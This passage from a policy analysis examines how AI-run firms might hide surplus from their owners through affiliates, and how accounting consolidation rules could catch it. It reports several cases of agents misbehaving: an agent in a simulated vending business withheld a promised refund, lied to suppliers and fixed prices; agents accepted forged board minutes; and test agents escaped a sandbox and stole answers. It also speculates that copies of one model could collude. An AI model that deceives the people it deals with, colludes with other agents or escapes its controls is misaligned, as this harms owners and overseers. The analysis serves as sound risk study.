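The draft strongly protects the owner by letting either the agent or the member decide to make a distribution, so the agent cannot keep cash by refusing to propose one. The member can also change the agent's training or dissolve the company. Insull's scattered shareholders had none of these powers.

But the AIC may distribute money only if it remains "adequately capitalized" afterwards. Among other conditions, its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum set by the Secretary of State, and its unrestricted cash must be at least that minimum. If it has total assets *A*, liabilities *L* and unrestricted cash *C* before a cash distribution, and the minimum is *M*, the distribution must be less than *A* − *L* − *M* and no more than *C* − *M*.

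Suppose an AIC has assets of 200, including 90 in cash, and liabilities of 80, and the minimum is 50. The asset test would allow a distribution of almost 70, but the cash test limits it to 40. If the agent moves 40 of the cash into an ordinary LLC that the AIC owns, the AIC's total assets stay at 200, but its own unrestricted cash falls to 50 and it can distribute nothing.

If the agent instead moves 60 in cash to a subsidiary, only 30 remains. The AIC is then inadequately capitalized, and its owner, the member, must put in another 20.

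| | Before | After moving 40 | After moving 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Cash in the AIC | 90 | 50 | 30 |
| Cash in the LLC | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Largest cash distribution | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| New cash the member owes | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The example assumes that the test counts only the AIC's own cash, as the draft's wording suggests, although regulators could interpret it differently. The example also assumes that an AIC may own an LLC. The draft bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC but does not explicitly bar it from owning an ordinary company, so ownership would probably depend on the AIC's stated purpose. Pledging 40 in cash to a friendly supplier would have the same effect, because the test excludes pledged cash.

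A member who read the records could order the agent to bring the money back, but might hesitate because an AIC must also have "sufficient capital" for its business, a phrase the draft does not define. If the agent warns that a payout would leave too little capital, a member who ignores the warning could lose protection from the company's debts. The rule protects creditors, but an agent could also use it to justify keeping cash.

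If the member is a corporation, its shareholders would have less protection. The draft gives them no right to see the AIC's records, and the documents that regulators collect would not be open to the public.

### Objections and the bill's status

Most critics have focused on who would pay for the harm an AIC causes. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* quotes Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, who sees no overall plan for dealing with the consequences. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the idea a solution in search of a problem. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that Andrew Baker of the University of California expects "an overly generous liability shield". By contrast, Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questioned whether the form would protect owners at all.

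Patibanda-Sanchez said the state is trying to define where liability falls rather than block it. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that Delaware would be irresponsible to ignore the subject, given the state's place in company law.

The proposal's origins have also drawn criticism. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that its public advocates are the official who would run the programme and the founder of a company helping to design it. Delaware's Department of State would not tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai.

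In October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House oversight committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents. He was concerned that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency*. The French report *« Aucun humain aux commandes »* reports that he set a deadline of November 9 and suggested that Congress might limit such state initiatives.

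The bill was still pending at the end of November, with the legislature due to return in January 2027, according to Fasken. Three-fifths of the members of each house must approve it because it would impose a tax.

### The algorithmic corporation

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, starting from the problem that AI agents are hard to identify. An agent can copy itself, divide a task among dozens of short-lived copies, or work with agents built by other companies. If one of them causes harm, a court may be unable to tell which one acted or for whom.

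One proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. A public registry would record its owners. The owners would give an AI manager a secret digital key, and an action would legally count as the company's only if it was taken with that key or a more limited permission derived from it. For example, the manager could let one agent spend up to $100 and another only read files. Banks and suppliers could check each permission against the registry.

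This would record which permission authorized each payment, information that investigators of human firms often lack. But a valid signature shows only that an agent had authority to pay, not whether an affiliate provided anything in return for a fee of 50.

The proposal relies on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis. An agent with almost any goal needs money, energy and above all computing power, without which it cannot run. If the A-corp holds these resources, its managers have reason to guard them, give broad permissions only to agents that share their goals, and avoid conduct that would lead a court to take the company's assets. Companies whose managers choose badly will run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with consistent goals, so fines and damages can influence them.

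They answer the objection that this treats software as if it had human desires by defining goals by behaviour. By their definition, an agent has a goal if it acts in ways that tend to bring about a certain result, whether or not it feels anything.

The thesis matters to owners because an agent that guards resources to serve its goals has much the same reason to keep surplus as the managers Jensen described. A dividend leaves it with less money and computing power. The market might not correct this, because a company that retains cash is less likely to run out of it.

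Arbel and colleagues recognize part of the difficulty, noting that an owner whose goals differ from the AI's might take all the assets as dividends and close the company. The owner of a successful A-corp might instead let the AI use some of the company's assets for its own purposes, as a kind of salary. It follows from the thesis that an agent that expected the owner to empty and close the company would have a reason to move money beyond the owner's reach beforehand, though so far this is only an argument.

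They doubt that agents would create a new A-corp for every copy, because registration and capital cost money and splitting up a business makes it harder to run. They note that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that A-corps would multiply endlessly, but sheltering surplus takes only one extra company, and services such as Meow's make it cheaper to form one.

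They also consider whether successful A-corps would contribute to gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence as AIs take over more of the economy. They reply that A-corps should be compared with what would happen otherwise, and that without them the gains from automation might go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, perhaps discouraging effort less than taxes on people do. Voters could also bar AIs from critical industries or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record.

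These replies assume that people keep their political power after losing much of their economic importance. "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) disputed this, arguing that governments serve citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work and taxes. Redistribution also depends on tax authorities finding the profits, so an affiliate that hid surplus from owners could reduce what the public received too.

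### What agents have done with a shop

Experiments in which AI agents run small businesses offer some evidence on whether the agents guard resources. In one experiment, Project Vend, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, to let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent chose the stock, set prices, dealt with suppliers and talked to customers, while people did the physical work.

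The agent was careless with the money. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800, largely because the agent bought metal cubes and sold them below cost. Customers talked it into giving discounts and free goods, and it passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Nobody could have collected that money, although on paper the instruction resembles diversion.

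In a second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models and better tools, and the business mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive to impose discipline. This agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on similar models, which may explain why the chief executive was a poor check on the first agent.

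Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* gave the agents running a similar machine forged company documents and minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. The agents accepted them, suspended the AI chief executive's authority and gave the inventory away. An outsider could presumably use the same trick to direct payments to an affiliate.

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench is a simulation, which makes it easier to compare models. In the first version, from February 2025, an agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, and ordered stock for a vending machine by email. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. Some of the model's runs failed badly. In one, it wrongly decided that its business had closed, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

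Later models did much better. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of about $8,000 over a simulated year. It also promised a customer a refund, decided not to pay it, and later counted unpaid refunds among its savings. It lied to suppliers to get lower prices, and in a version of the simulation with competing machines it organized price-fixing.

Andon Labs had told the model to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, so these results don't show that the model would hoard money without such an instruction. They suggest that a capable agent may deceive people to keep cash when it is rewarded for keeping it. A firm that judges an agent by the firm's bank balance gives the agent the same incentive, because every dividend lowers that balance. The model may also have recognized that it was in a simulation, and might act differently with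 real customers.

No agent in these experiments used an affiliate to keep surplus from owners. The experiments weren't designed to test this, since the agents had no second company and no duty to pay an owner. WHYY's coverage of Delaware's plan mentions reports in 2026 of agents acting without authorization. Those reports show that agents can exceed their instructions, but not that they would do so to keep money from owners.

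## How an AI-run organization could shelter surplus, and which consolidation rules would reach it

The agents in the shop experiments had no second company to pay, so any forecast of how an AI-run organization would shelter surplus has to rely mainly on argument. A simple model of costs and risks, in which all figures are illustrative, can at least show what the answer depends on.

### When sheltering pays

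Suppose a payout rule requires a firm to pay its owners a share *p* of its surplus. If managers move an amount *x* to an entity outside the rule's scope, they keep control of *px* that the owners would have received. Setting up and running the entity costs *c*. There is a chance *q* that somebody discovers the transfer. The firm then has to pay the owners the *px* after all, and the managers suffer a penalty of *f* times that amount. Their expected gain is

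*px*[1 − *q*(1 + *f*)] − *c*.

The cost of the entity only sets the minimum surplus worth sheltering. Whether managers can expect to gain at all depends on the chance of discovery, *q*, and the penalty as a multiple of the amount withheld, *f*. If *q*(1 + *f*) is 1 or more, they can't expect to gain even if entities are free. When the penalty equals the amount withheld, so that *f* is 1, a 50 percent chance of discovery is enough to remove the expected gain.

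Suppose *p* is 60 percent, *f* is 1 and managers want to shelter $5 million. They can pay it all to one entity, with a 30 percent chance of discovery, or pay $50,000 to each of 100 entities. Small payments attract less attention, so each of the 100 entities has a 5 percent chance of discovery.

| Cost of each entity | Expected gain with one entity | Expected gain with 100 entities |
|---|---|---|
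| $24,000 | $1,176,000 | $300,000 |
| $240 | $1,199,760 | $2,676,000 |

Lower costs per entity matter little to managers who use only one, but they make it worthwhile to use a hundred. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, soniafpearson argues that the time it takes people to form shell companies and find loopholes naturally limits human evasion. An AI system with many subagents would not have that limit.

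Complete logs and cheap audits make spreading the money out less useful to the managers. The table's figures hold only if finding one entity does not lead an investigator to the rest. With 100 entities, the chance that somebody finds at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. If the investigator then uses the firm's payment log to find the other 99, the managers can expect to lose about $3 million. Spreading the money out helps them only while nothing in the records connects the entities.

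Auditors who work by hand usually check a sample of payments, whereas an automated audit could check all of them. But most of the payments it flags may be innocent. Suppose one payment in 100 shelters surplus, and the audit flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of honest payments. Out of 10,000 payments, it would flag 90 that shelter surplus and 495 honest ones. A flag alone is therefore weak grounds for a penalty, though it is a good reason to ask for an explanation.

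The auditor may also be an AI system. soniafpearson doubts that people could be confident an AI prosecutor would not collude with the AI it was prosecuting. The same doubt applies to an auditor that runs on the same model as the manager. Owners could use another developer's model for the audit, and simpler software to check the firm's log against its bank's records.

Penalties are harder to arrange than audits. A human manager can be fired, fined or jailed. In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, points out that no prison sentence would deter an AI agent. If a court fines the firm instead, the owners pay. If the agent is indifferent to the fine, *f* is zero, and the expected gain from the 100 cheap entities is $876,000 even with a 70 percent chance of discovery.

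A more promising penalty would take away the control the agent was trying to keep. Owners could replace the agent or cut its spending limits, but replacing it with a copy of the same model with the same instructions may change very little.

### Routes out of the rule

Managers and controlling shareholders have already used most of the routes an AI agent could take to shelter surplus. These routes affect the firm's accounts differently, so they weaken different payout rules.

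| Route | What the firm records | Measure of surplus it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Fee to an affiliate for little or nothing | An expense | Profit and cash |
| Loan to an affiliate | Money owed to the firm | Cash |
| Computing capacity bought in advance | A prepaid asset, later an expense | Cash at once, profit later |
| Cash placed in a venture | A stake in the venture | Cash |
| Reciprocal holdings | An investment in shares | Cash as a share of total assets |

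Prepaid computing capacity has no close parallel in the older cases. It is useful to an AI agent whatever the agent's goals, and a firm cannot easily distribute it to shareholders as a dividend. Firms also have good reasons to pay early, such as a discount or a shortage of chips. A purchase is suspicious when it is far larger than the firm's work requires, especially if the seller is an affiliate that could later return the money.

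Reciprocal holdings need not use up any cash. If two firms each buy 50 of new shares in the other, the payments cancel out, but both firms report 50 more in assets. A rule that limits cash to a fraction of total assets then lets each firm keep more cash. Each firm also gains a friendly shareholder, which leaves its other owners with a smaller share of the votes if they want to demand a payout.

### Two firms run by copies of one model

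Most of these routes need someone at the receiving entity who will hold the money for the managers' purposes. Fastow relied on subordinates at Enron, and Insull on companies whose boards he controlled. Those links left evidence that investigators could follow, but two firms whose agents are copies of one model might cooperate without such links.

Suppose firms A and B have different owners, and each has licensed the same model to manage its money. This year A has a surplus of 100, while B has none and is short of money for its projects. A's agent pays B a fee of 50 for worthless advice. A's owners receive 30 instead of 60, as in the earlier example of a fee. Next year the positions reverse, and B's agent pays 50 to A. Over the two years, each agent has more money to spend, and the owners of both firms receive less.

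The timing matters because a fee adds to the surplus of the firm that receives it. If B had nothing to spend the 50 on and was under the same payout rule, it would have to pay 30 of it to its own owners. The arrangement works best between firms that have spare cash at different times. It resembles the internal capital market of a business group, except that A's owners have no stake in the projects they fund at B.

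Human managers could make the same bargain, but they would normally have to discuss it and trust each other. Copies might not need to discuss it, because each could predict that the other would reason as it does. If A's agent expects its copy to return the favour, it needs no contract, so a court would have no contract to find.

Whether copies would do this is uncertain. Arbel and colleagues note that AI agents in a cluster may have identical or competing goals, because their goals depend on instructions and accumulated memories as well as training. An agent instructed to maximize B's bank balance has a reason to take A's money and give nothing back.

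AI agents have already broken rules to reach a goal. In July 2026, as soniafpearson describes, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed cybersecurity test environment, hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole the test's answers. But OpenAI had built these agents and set their task. Silent cooperation between rival firms over money is much more speculative.

Similar behaviour is also weak evidence of cooperation. Two copies with similar information may choose the same supplier because it is the best one.

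### What the related-party rules cover

The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 24 Related Party Disclosures* (IAS 24) counts as related parties members of the same group, joint ventures, people who control or strongly influence the firm, its senior managers, their close families, and companies those people control. A firm may claim that a related-party deal was on ordinary market terms only if it can substantiate the claim.

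A and B are in none of these categories. IAS 24 defines key management personnel as persons with authority and responsibility for running the firm, and the model that A and B share is not a person. Even a human director who sat on both boards would not make the firms related under IAS 24 for that reason alone.

The model's developer might be a related party of each firm. IAS 24 treats a company that provides key management services to another as a related party, and requires the client to disclose what it pays for them. An accountant would have to decide whether the developer was providing management or just selling software, since a supplier is not a related party just because a customer depends on it. Even if the developer was providing management, the firms would disclose their payments to it, not the 50 that A paid B.

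IAS 24 also directs accountants to consider the substance of a relationship and not merely its legal form. An auditor could use this instruction if there was evidence that the two agents were acting as one. But it guides how accountants apply the listed categories of related parties, and does not obviously add a category for firms whose agents think alike.

The American rules (ASC 850) are somewhat broader. According to Deloitte's *5.3 Related-Party Transactions*, they cover a party that can significantly influence the policies of both sides of a deal, so that one of them "might be prevented from fully pursuing its own separate interests". The developer or a contractor who can change both agents' instructions might have that kind of influence. The accounting firm PwC similarly advises that a shared board member's other relationships or rights may call for a closer look.

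The case for finding that A and B are related parties is weaker if no outsider has that influence, since A's agent does not influence B's agent merely because both would make the same choice. Both sets of rules were also designed for disclosure, so even a related-party finding would not by itself add the 50 back to A's surplus.

### De facto agents

The concept of a de facto agent in consolidation rules comes closer to the problem. A de facto agent is a party that acts on an investor's behalf, and accountants consider its powers and interests together with the investor's. Under IFRS 10, the relationship need not involve a contract. The IASB's explanation, reproduced by Better Regulation, calls this a "non-contractual agency relationship".

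IFRS 10 gives examples of parties that might be de facto agents:

- related parties
- a party that received its interest in the entity as a gift or loan from the investor
- a party that cannot finance itself without the investor's subordinated support, which ranks behind other creditors
- a company with mostly the same directors, or the same senior managers, as the investor
- a close business partner, such as a professional firm and one of its significant clients

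Chewco would have raised suspicion on several of these grounds, since it depended on Enron's guarantee and an Enron employee ran it. The American list for variable interest entities is similar and explicitly includes employees.

Neither A nor B directs the other, so the relationship fails the test unless the same outsider directs both. The example of shared senior managers seems to fit A and B, if an accountant is willing to treat the model as a manager, but the examples are only signs that one party may be able to direct another.

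Accountants would also have to find that A had an economic interest in B. IFRS 10 counts access to an entity's future liquidity as a possible return, so A's expectation of getting its 50 back might qualify. The American rules, quoted in Deloitte's *4.3 Identifying a Variable Interest*, define a variable interest as a contractual, ownership or other pecuniary interest whose value changes with the entity's net assets. A's expectation is less likely to meet this definition, because it rests only on a prediction by A's agent about how B's agent will behave.

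A company that operates both agents could also avoid consolidation because its fee may not count as a variable interest. Deloitte's *4.4 Decision-Maker or Service-Provider Fees* explains that a decision-maker's fee is not a variable interest if it is a fair market fee for the work and the decision-maker has no other significant interest in the entity. A contractor could therefore run many firms for ordinary subscription fees without consolidating any of them. PwC notes an exception where power has been separated from economic interest to try to avoid consolidation, but an auditor would need evidence of that purpose.

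### Six rules and five cases

A common-operator test would treat entities as one group if the same party directs the people or operates the AI agents that decide how to spend their cash. For an AI agent, the operator is whoever can change its instructions, set its spending limits or shut it down. The test would not require an ownership stake, so it would also cover contractors with the same operator that are paid market fees.

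Unlike most consolidation tests, a presumption of inclusion would count money as the firm's until managers showed that it had really left their control. It would cover the surplus of any entity that the firm helped to set up, manages, guarantees or funds, and any payment above a set size to anyone else. IFRS 10 already treats a company's role in designing an entity as a sign that it may have obtained power over it, but not as proof of control.

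In the table, "yes" means the rule would bring the entity, or the surplus it holds, into the accounts used for the payout. "Equity threshold" means a rule that includes any entity whose outside equity at risk is less than 10 percent of its assets.

| Rule | Chewco | Bank conduit | Hyperion | Ring of companies | Two firms run by copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership | No | No | No | Yes at 51%, no at 30% | No |
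| Equity threshold | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| Majority of expected losses | Yes | No, if an outsider buys a small note | Possibly | Yes at 51%, no at 30% | No |
| Power plus economics | Probably | Yes | Meta says no | Yes at 51%, uncertain at 30% | No |
| Common operator | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, if the same people run it | Only if one party operates both agents |
| Presumption of inclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless Meta rebuts it | Yes | Yes, for large payments |

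Of the tests accountants have used, the one that combines power over an entity with exposure to its profits and losses performs best. In IFRS 10's example of a bank conduit, the sponsor approves the assets, arranges the funding, receives any leftover profit and supports the conduit against losses. The sponsor must consolidate the conduit, even though it charges only a market-rate management fee and has a duty to act for all the investors.

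Another example in the standard gives some support to Meta's position on Hyperion. In it, an entity only collects customers' debts, and the only decisions that matter are those that arise when a customer defaults. Whoever can make those decisions has power over the entity even before anyone has defaulted. Meta can similarly argue that finding new tenants matters most, although nobody will need to do it unless Meta leaves. Its critics can reply that Meta decides whether to leave.

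Wrongly including Hyperion in a payout rule would hardly change the surplus, because the venture has buildings and debt but little spare cash. A payout rule can therefore cover more entities than an accounting standard. Under an accounting standard, adding $27 billion of assets and the related debt would change how lenders judged the company.

The common-operator test is clear when one contractor directs both agents. It fails when two sets of owners separately license the same model and write their own instructions. A broader test could combine all firms that use the same model, but a few models may serve a very large share of the economy, and most of those firms would have nothing else in common.

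A test of payments avoids that problem. If A pays B more than a set amount and both use the same model, A would have to add the payment back to its surplus until A showed what it had received in return. In the example, the surplus would return to 100 and the payout to 60. B's assets would stay out of A's accounts.

The strength of a presumption depends on how easily managers can rebut it. The presumption for SPEs before Enron collapsed was weak, because managers could rebut it with 3 percent outside equity and an independent owner. A stronger version would require an independent person to confirm that the recipient did the work and that no one at the firm could get the money back or decide how to spend it.

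### Counting the widest group

A payout rule should count surplus across the widest group of entities that managers can influence, but require only the owners' share to be paid out. The earlier example of a parent that owns 51 percent of a subsidiary shows why. Look-through taxation already applies the same principle to some foreign subsidiaries' income.

Consolidation usually requires one company to be the parent, which is awkward when an operator directs many companies and owns none. The IASB faced a similar problem with human owners. A person who directs two companies can tell either to act for the other. Under the earlier wording on de facto agents, both companies could have had to conclude that they controlled the same third company, although the IASB holds that at most one party can control an entity. In July 2024 the IASB softened the wording to say that such a company "might" be a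 de facto agent.

A payout rule could avoid having to choose a parent company by using combined accounts, which add together the accounts of companies under common control and cancel the dealings between them. The rule could then divide the surplus among the owners of each company. It would have to divide the surplus according to where it arose, or managers could move it to the company whose owners they preferred.

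### Human approval for new entities

Knobel, writing in ACAMS Today, expects that AI agents could form hundreds of companies. He proposes that every company have at least one human whose identity the authorities have checked in person, and who is liable if no other human is. Countries could require this person to live in the country and could require a licensed professional to confirm that the person exists. Knobel would suspend remote company formation until officials can reliably tell a real applicant from a generated video.

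He would repeat the check whenever a company changed hands. Otherwise an agent could buy a "shelf company", one formed in advance for sale. He adds that the requirement would help against rings, where company A owns company B and B owns A.

The proposal is mainly about crime, and it would not stop an agent from paying someone to act as the human. For a payout rule, the person who approves a new entity should also answer to the owners, since a manager who wants to keep surplus would approve an affiliate. Approval is also a weaker check when one person handles hundreds of requests. It might work better if it covered fewer events, such as a firm's first large payment to any company, new or old.

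### Ownership registers

Registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, could help an auditor discover that two affiliates belong to the same manager. Citing his organization's 2025 Financial Secrecy Index, Knobel reports that only a few of the more than 140 jurisdictions it covers have public registers.

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 created a federal register of company owners in the United States, open to officials and some banks but not to the public. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies that register to do business there still have to report. As long as that exemption stands, an affiliate formed in Delaware does not have to report its owners.

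In the European Union, the Court of Justice struck down general public access to beneficial ownership registers in 2022. A 2024 directive gave member states until July 10, 2026, to give access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering. A shareholder looking for a missing dividend may not qualify. EU law also requires member states to let people form at least private limited companies online, which makes affiliates easier to create.

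Even a complete public register of owners would reveal little about A and B, because they have different owners. A register would help with a common-operator test only if it also recorded who can change the instructions of the agent in charge. The registry for Arbel and colleagues' proposed algorithmic corporations would tie an agent's actions to human owners, but one operator could still manage companies for many owners.

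### Borrowing from the rules on step-in risk

During the financial crisis, banks rescued conduits, structured investment vehicles and money market funds to protect their own reputations, even though no contract required them to. In response, the Basel Committee's *Identification and management of step-in risk* (2017) set out guidelines for identifying unconsolidated entities that a bank might rescue.

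*Step-in risk* (2021), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, sets out the procedure. A bank lists the unconsolidated entities it sponsors, invests in or is otherwise exposed to. It may leave out any that are too small to matter or that the law forbids it to support. It then assesses the rest on factors such as shared branding, its influence over the entity, the entity's debt and any history of support.

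If the bank finds a significant risk, it estimates the possible cost and chooses a response. It might include the entity in the accounts that regulators use, set an internal limit on its exposure or disclose the risk. The risk carries no automatic capital charge, but supervisors can challenge the bank's assessment and may impose a punitive charge if the bank later gives support beyond its obligations.

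A payout rule could use the same procedure with the direction of the money reversed. Managers would list every outside entity that had received significant cash and assess whether the firm could expect to draw on it later. A history of money returning in lean years would count as a warning sign, even without a contract. This test might identify A and B, but only after the first repayment.

The main weakness of the guidelines is that the bank assesses itself. Supervisors can correct a bad assessment because they have access to the bank's records and the power to punish it. A firm's shareholders usually have neither, so a payout rule would need an auditor or regulator to correct the firm's assessment. The guidelines also generally let banks leave out non-financial companies, where most sheltered surplus would probably be.

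### Objections and replies

Wider consolidation could damage ring-fencing, which project companies and captive insurers use for legitimate reasons, if it forced an entity to hand over money that its own creditors rely on. The rule should therefore count only the surplus that remains after the entity's debts and genuine reserves. Counting that surplus would preserve the legal separation, because it does not give the parent's creditors a claim on the entity's assets.

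Managers would then have a reason to call everything a reserve. IFRS 10's strict test for ring-fenced assets could help. It lets accountants treat part of a company as a separate entity only if specified assets are the sole source of payment for specified claims and the rest of the company can use none of the returns from those assets. Cash that managers could later spend on another project would fail the test.

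Group accounts can also hide what a payout rule is supposed to reveal. If one company has a surplus of 100 and its sister company loses 60, the group reports 40, and the outside shareholders of the profitable company may never learn that their money covered the loss. IAS 24 requires each company to disclose payments between group members in its own accounts, but consolidated accounts leave them out. The firm should therefore publish both the group total and a list of these payments, which would be easy to produce from a complete log.

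A more persistent complaint is that broad tests depend too much on judgement. The IASB's *Determination of a ‘De Facto Agent’* (2024), a staff paper on the amendment to IFRS 10, reports that some of the 37 respondents, mostly national standard-setters, found the de facto agent rules difficult to apply. Some asked for a project to clarify when a company is not an agent of its sister company. The staff thought this went beyond a minor amendment. The board had earlier weighed the cost of new guidance and invited people to send it specific questions instead.

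Fixed numerical thresholds are easier to apply than judgement but easier to design around. Enron designed entities around the 3 percent rule, and banks used expected-loss notes to avoid consolidation. An AI agent could probably find such workarounds more cheaply than a team of bankers. The best compromise is to use a fixed threshold to decide which entities managers must explain, and judgement to assess the explanations. Honest firms would still face some uncertainty and expense.

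Consolidation rules cannot reach surplus that managers shelter without using another entity. Managers can spend it on poor projects, as the oil companies Jensen described did, or build up reserves inside the firm. Prepaid computing capacity from an unrelated supplier is harder to classify, because it may be an investment or a store of surplus. A payout rule could count capacity beyond a year's normal use as surplus. A firm that uses 40 a year and prepays 200 would have to count 160 as surplus, unless someone independent of its managers approved the larger purchase. The limit might keep a fast-growing firm from getting a good discount.

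Finally, AI managers may not want surplus at all. soniafpearson expects most capable agents to find money useful, but imagines one that wants only to read Proust and needs just enough money to pay for the computing power. An agent might also rewrite its own instructions so that fines and rewards no longer affect it. If agents don't want to keep surplus, rules against sheltering it will add costs without preventing any sheltering.

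There would still be a case for the rules if agents had no wish to keep surplus, because the people who instruct them may want to keep it. A human manager could tell an agent to maximize the cash under the firm's control, and the agent might form affiliates and make payments to them as ordinary steps in its task, with the same effect on owners. Whether agents want to keep surplus does affect how much protection is worth paying for. Logs and a list of affiliates are useful for ordinary audits anyway, but in-person checks on every new company would be hard to justify if only a few managers were likely to misuse such companies.
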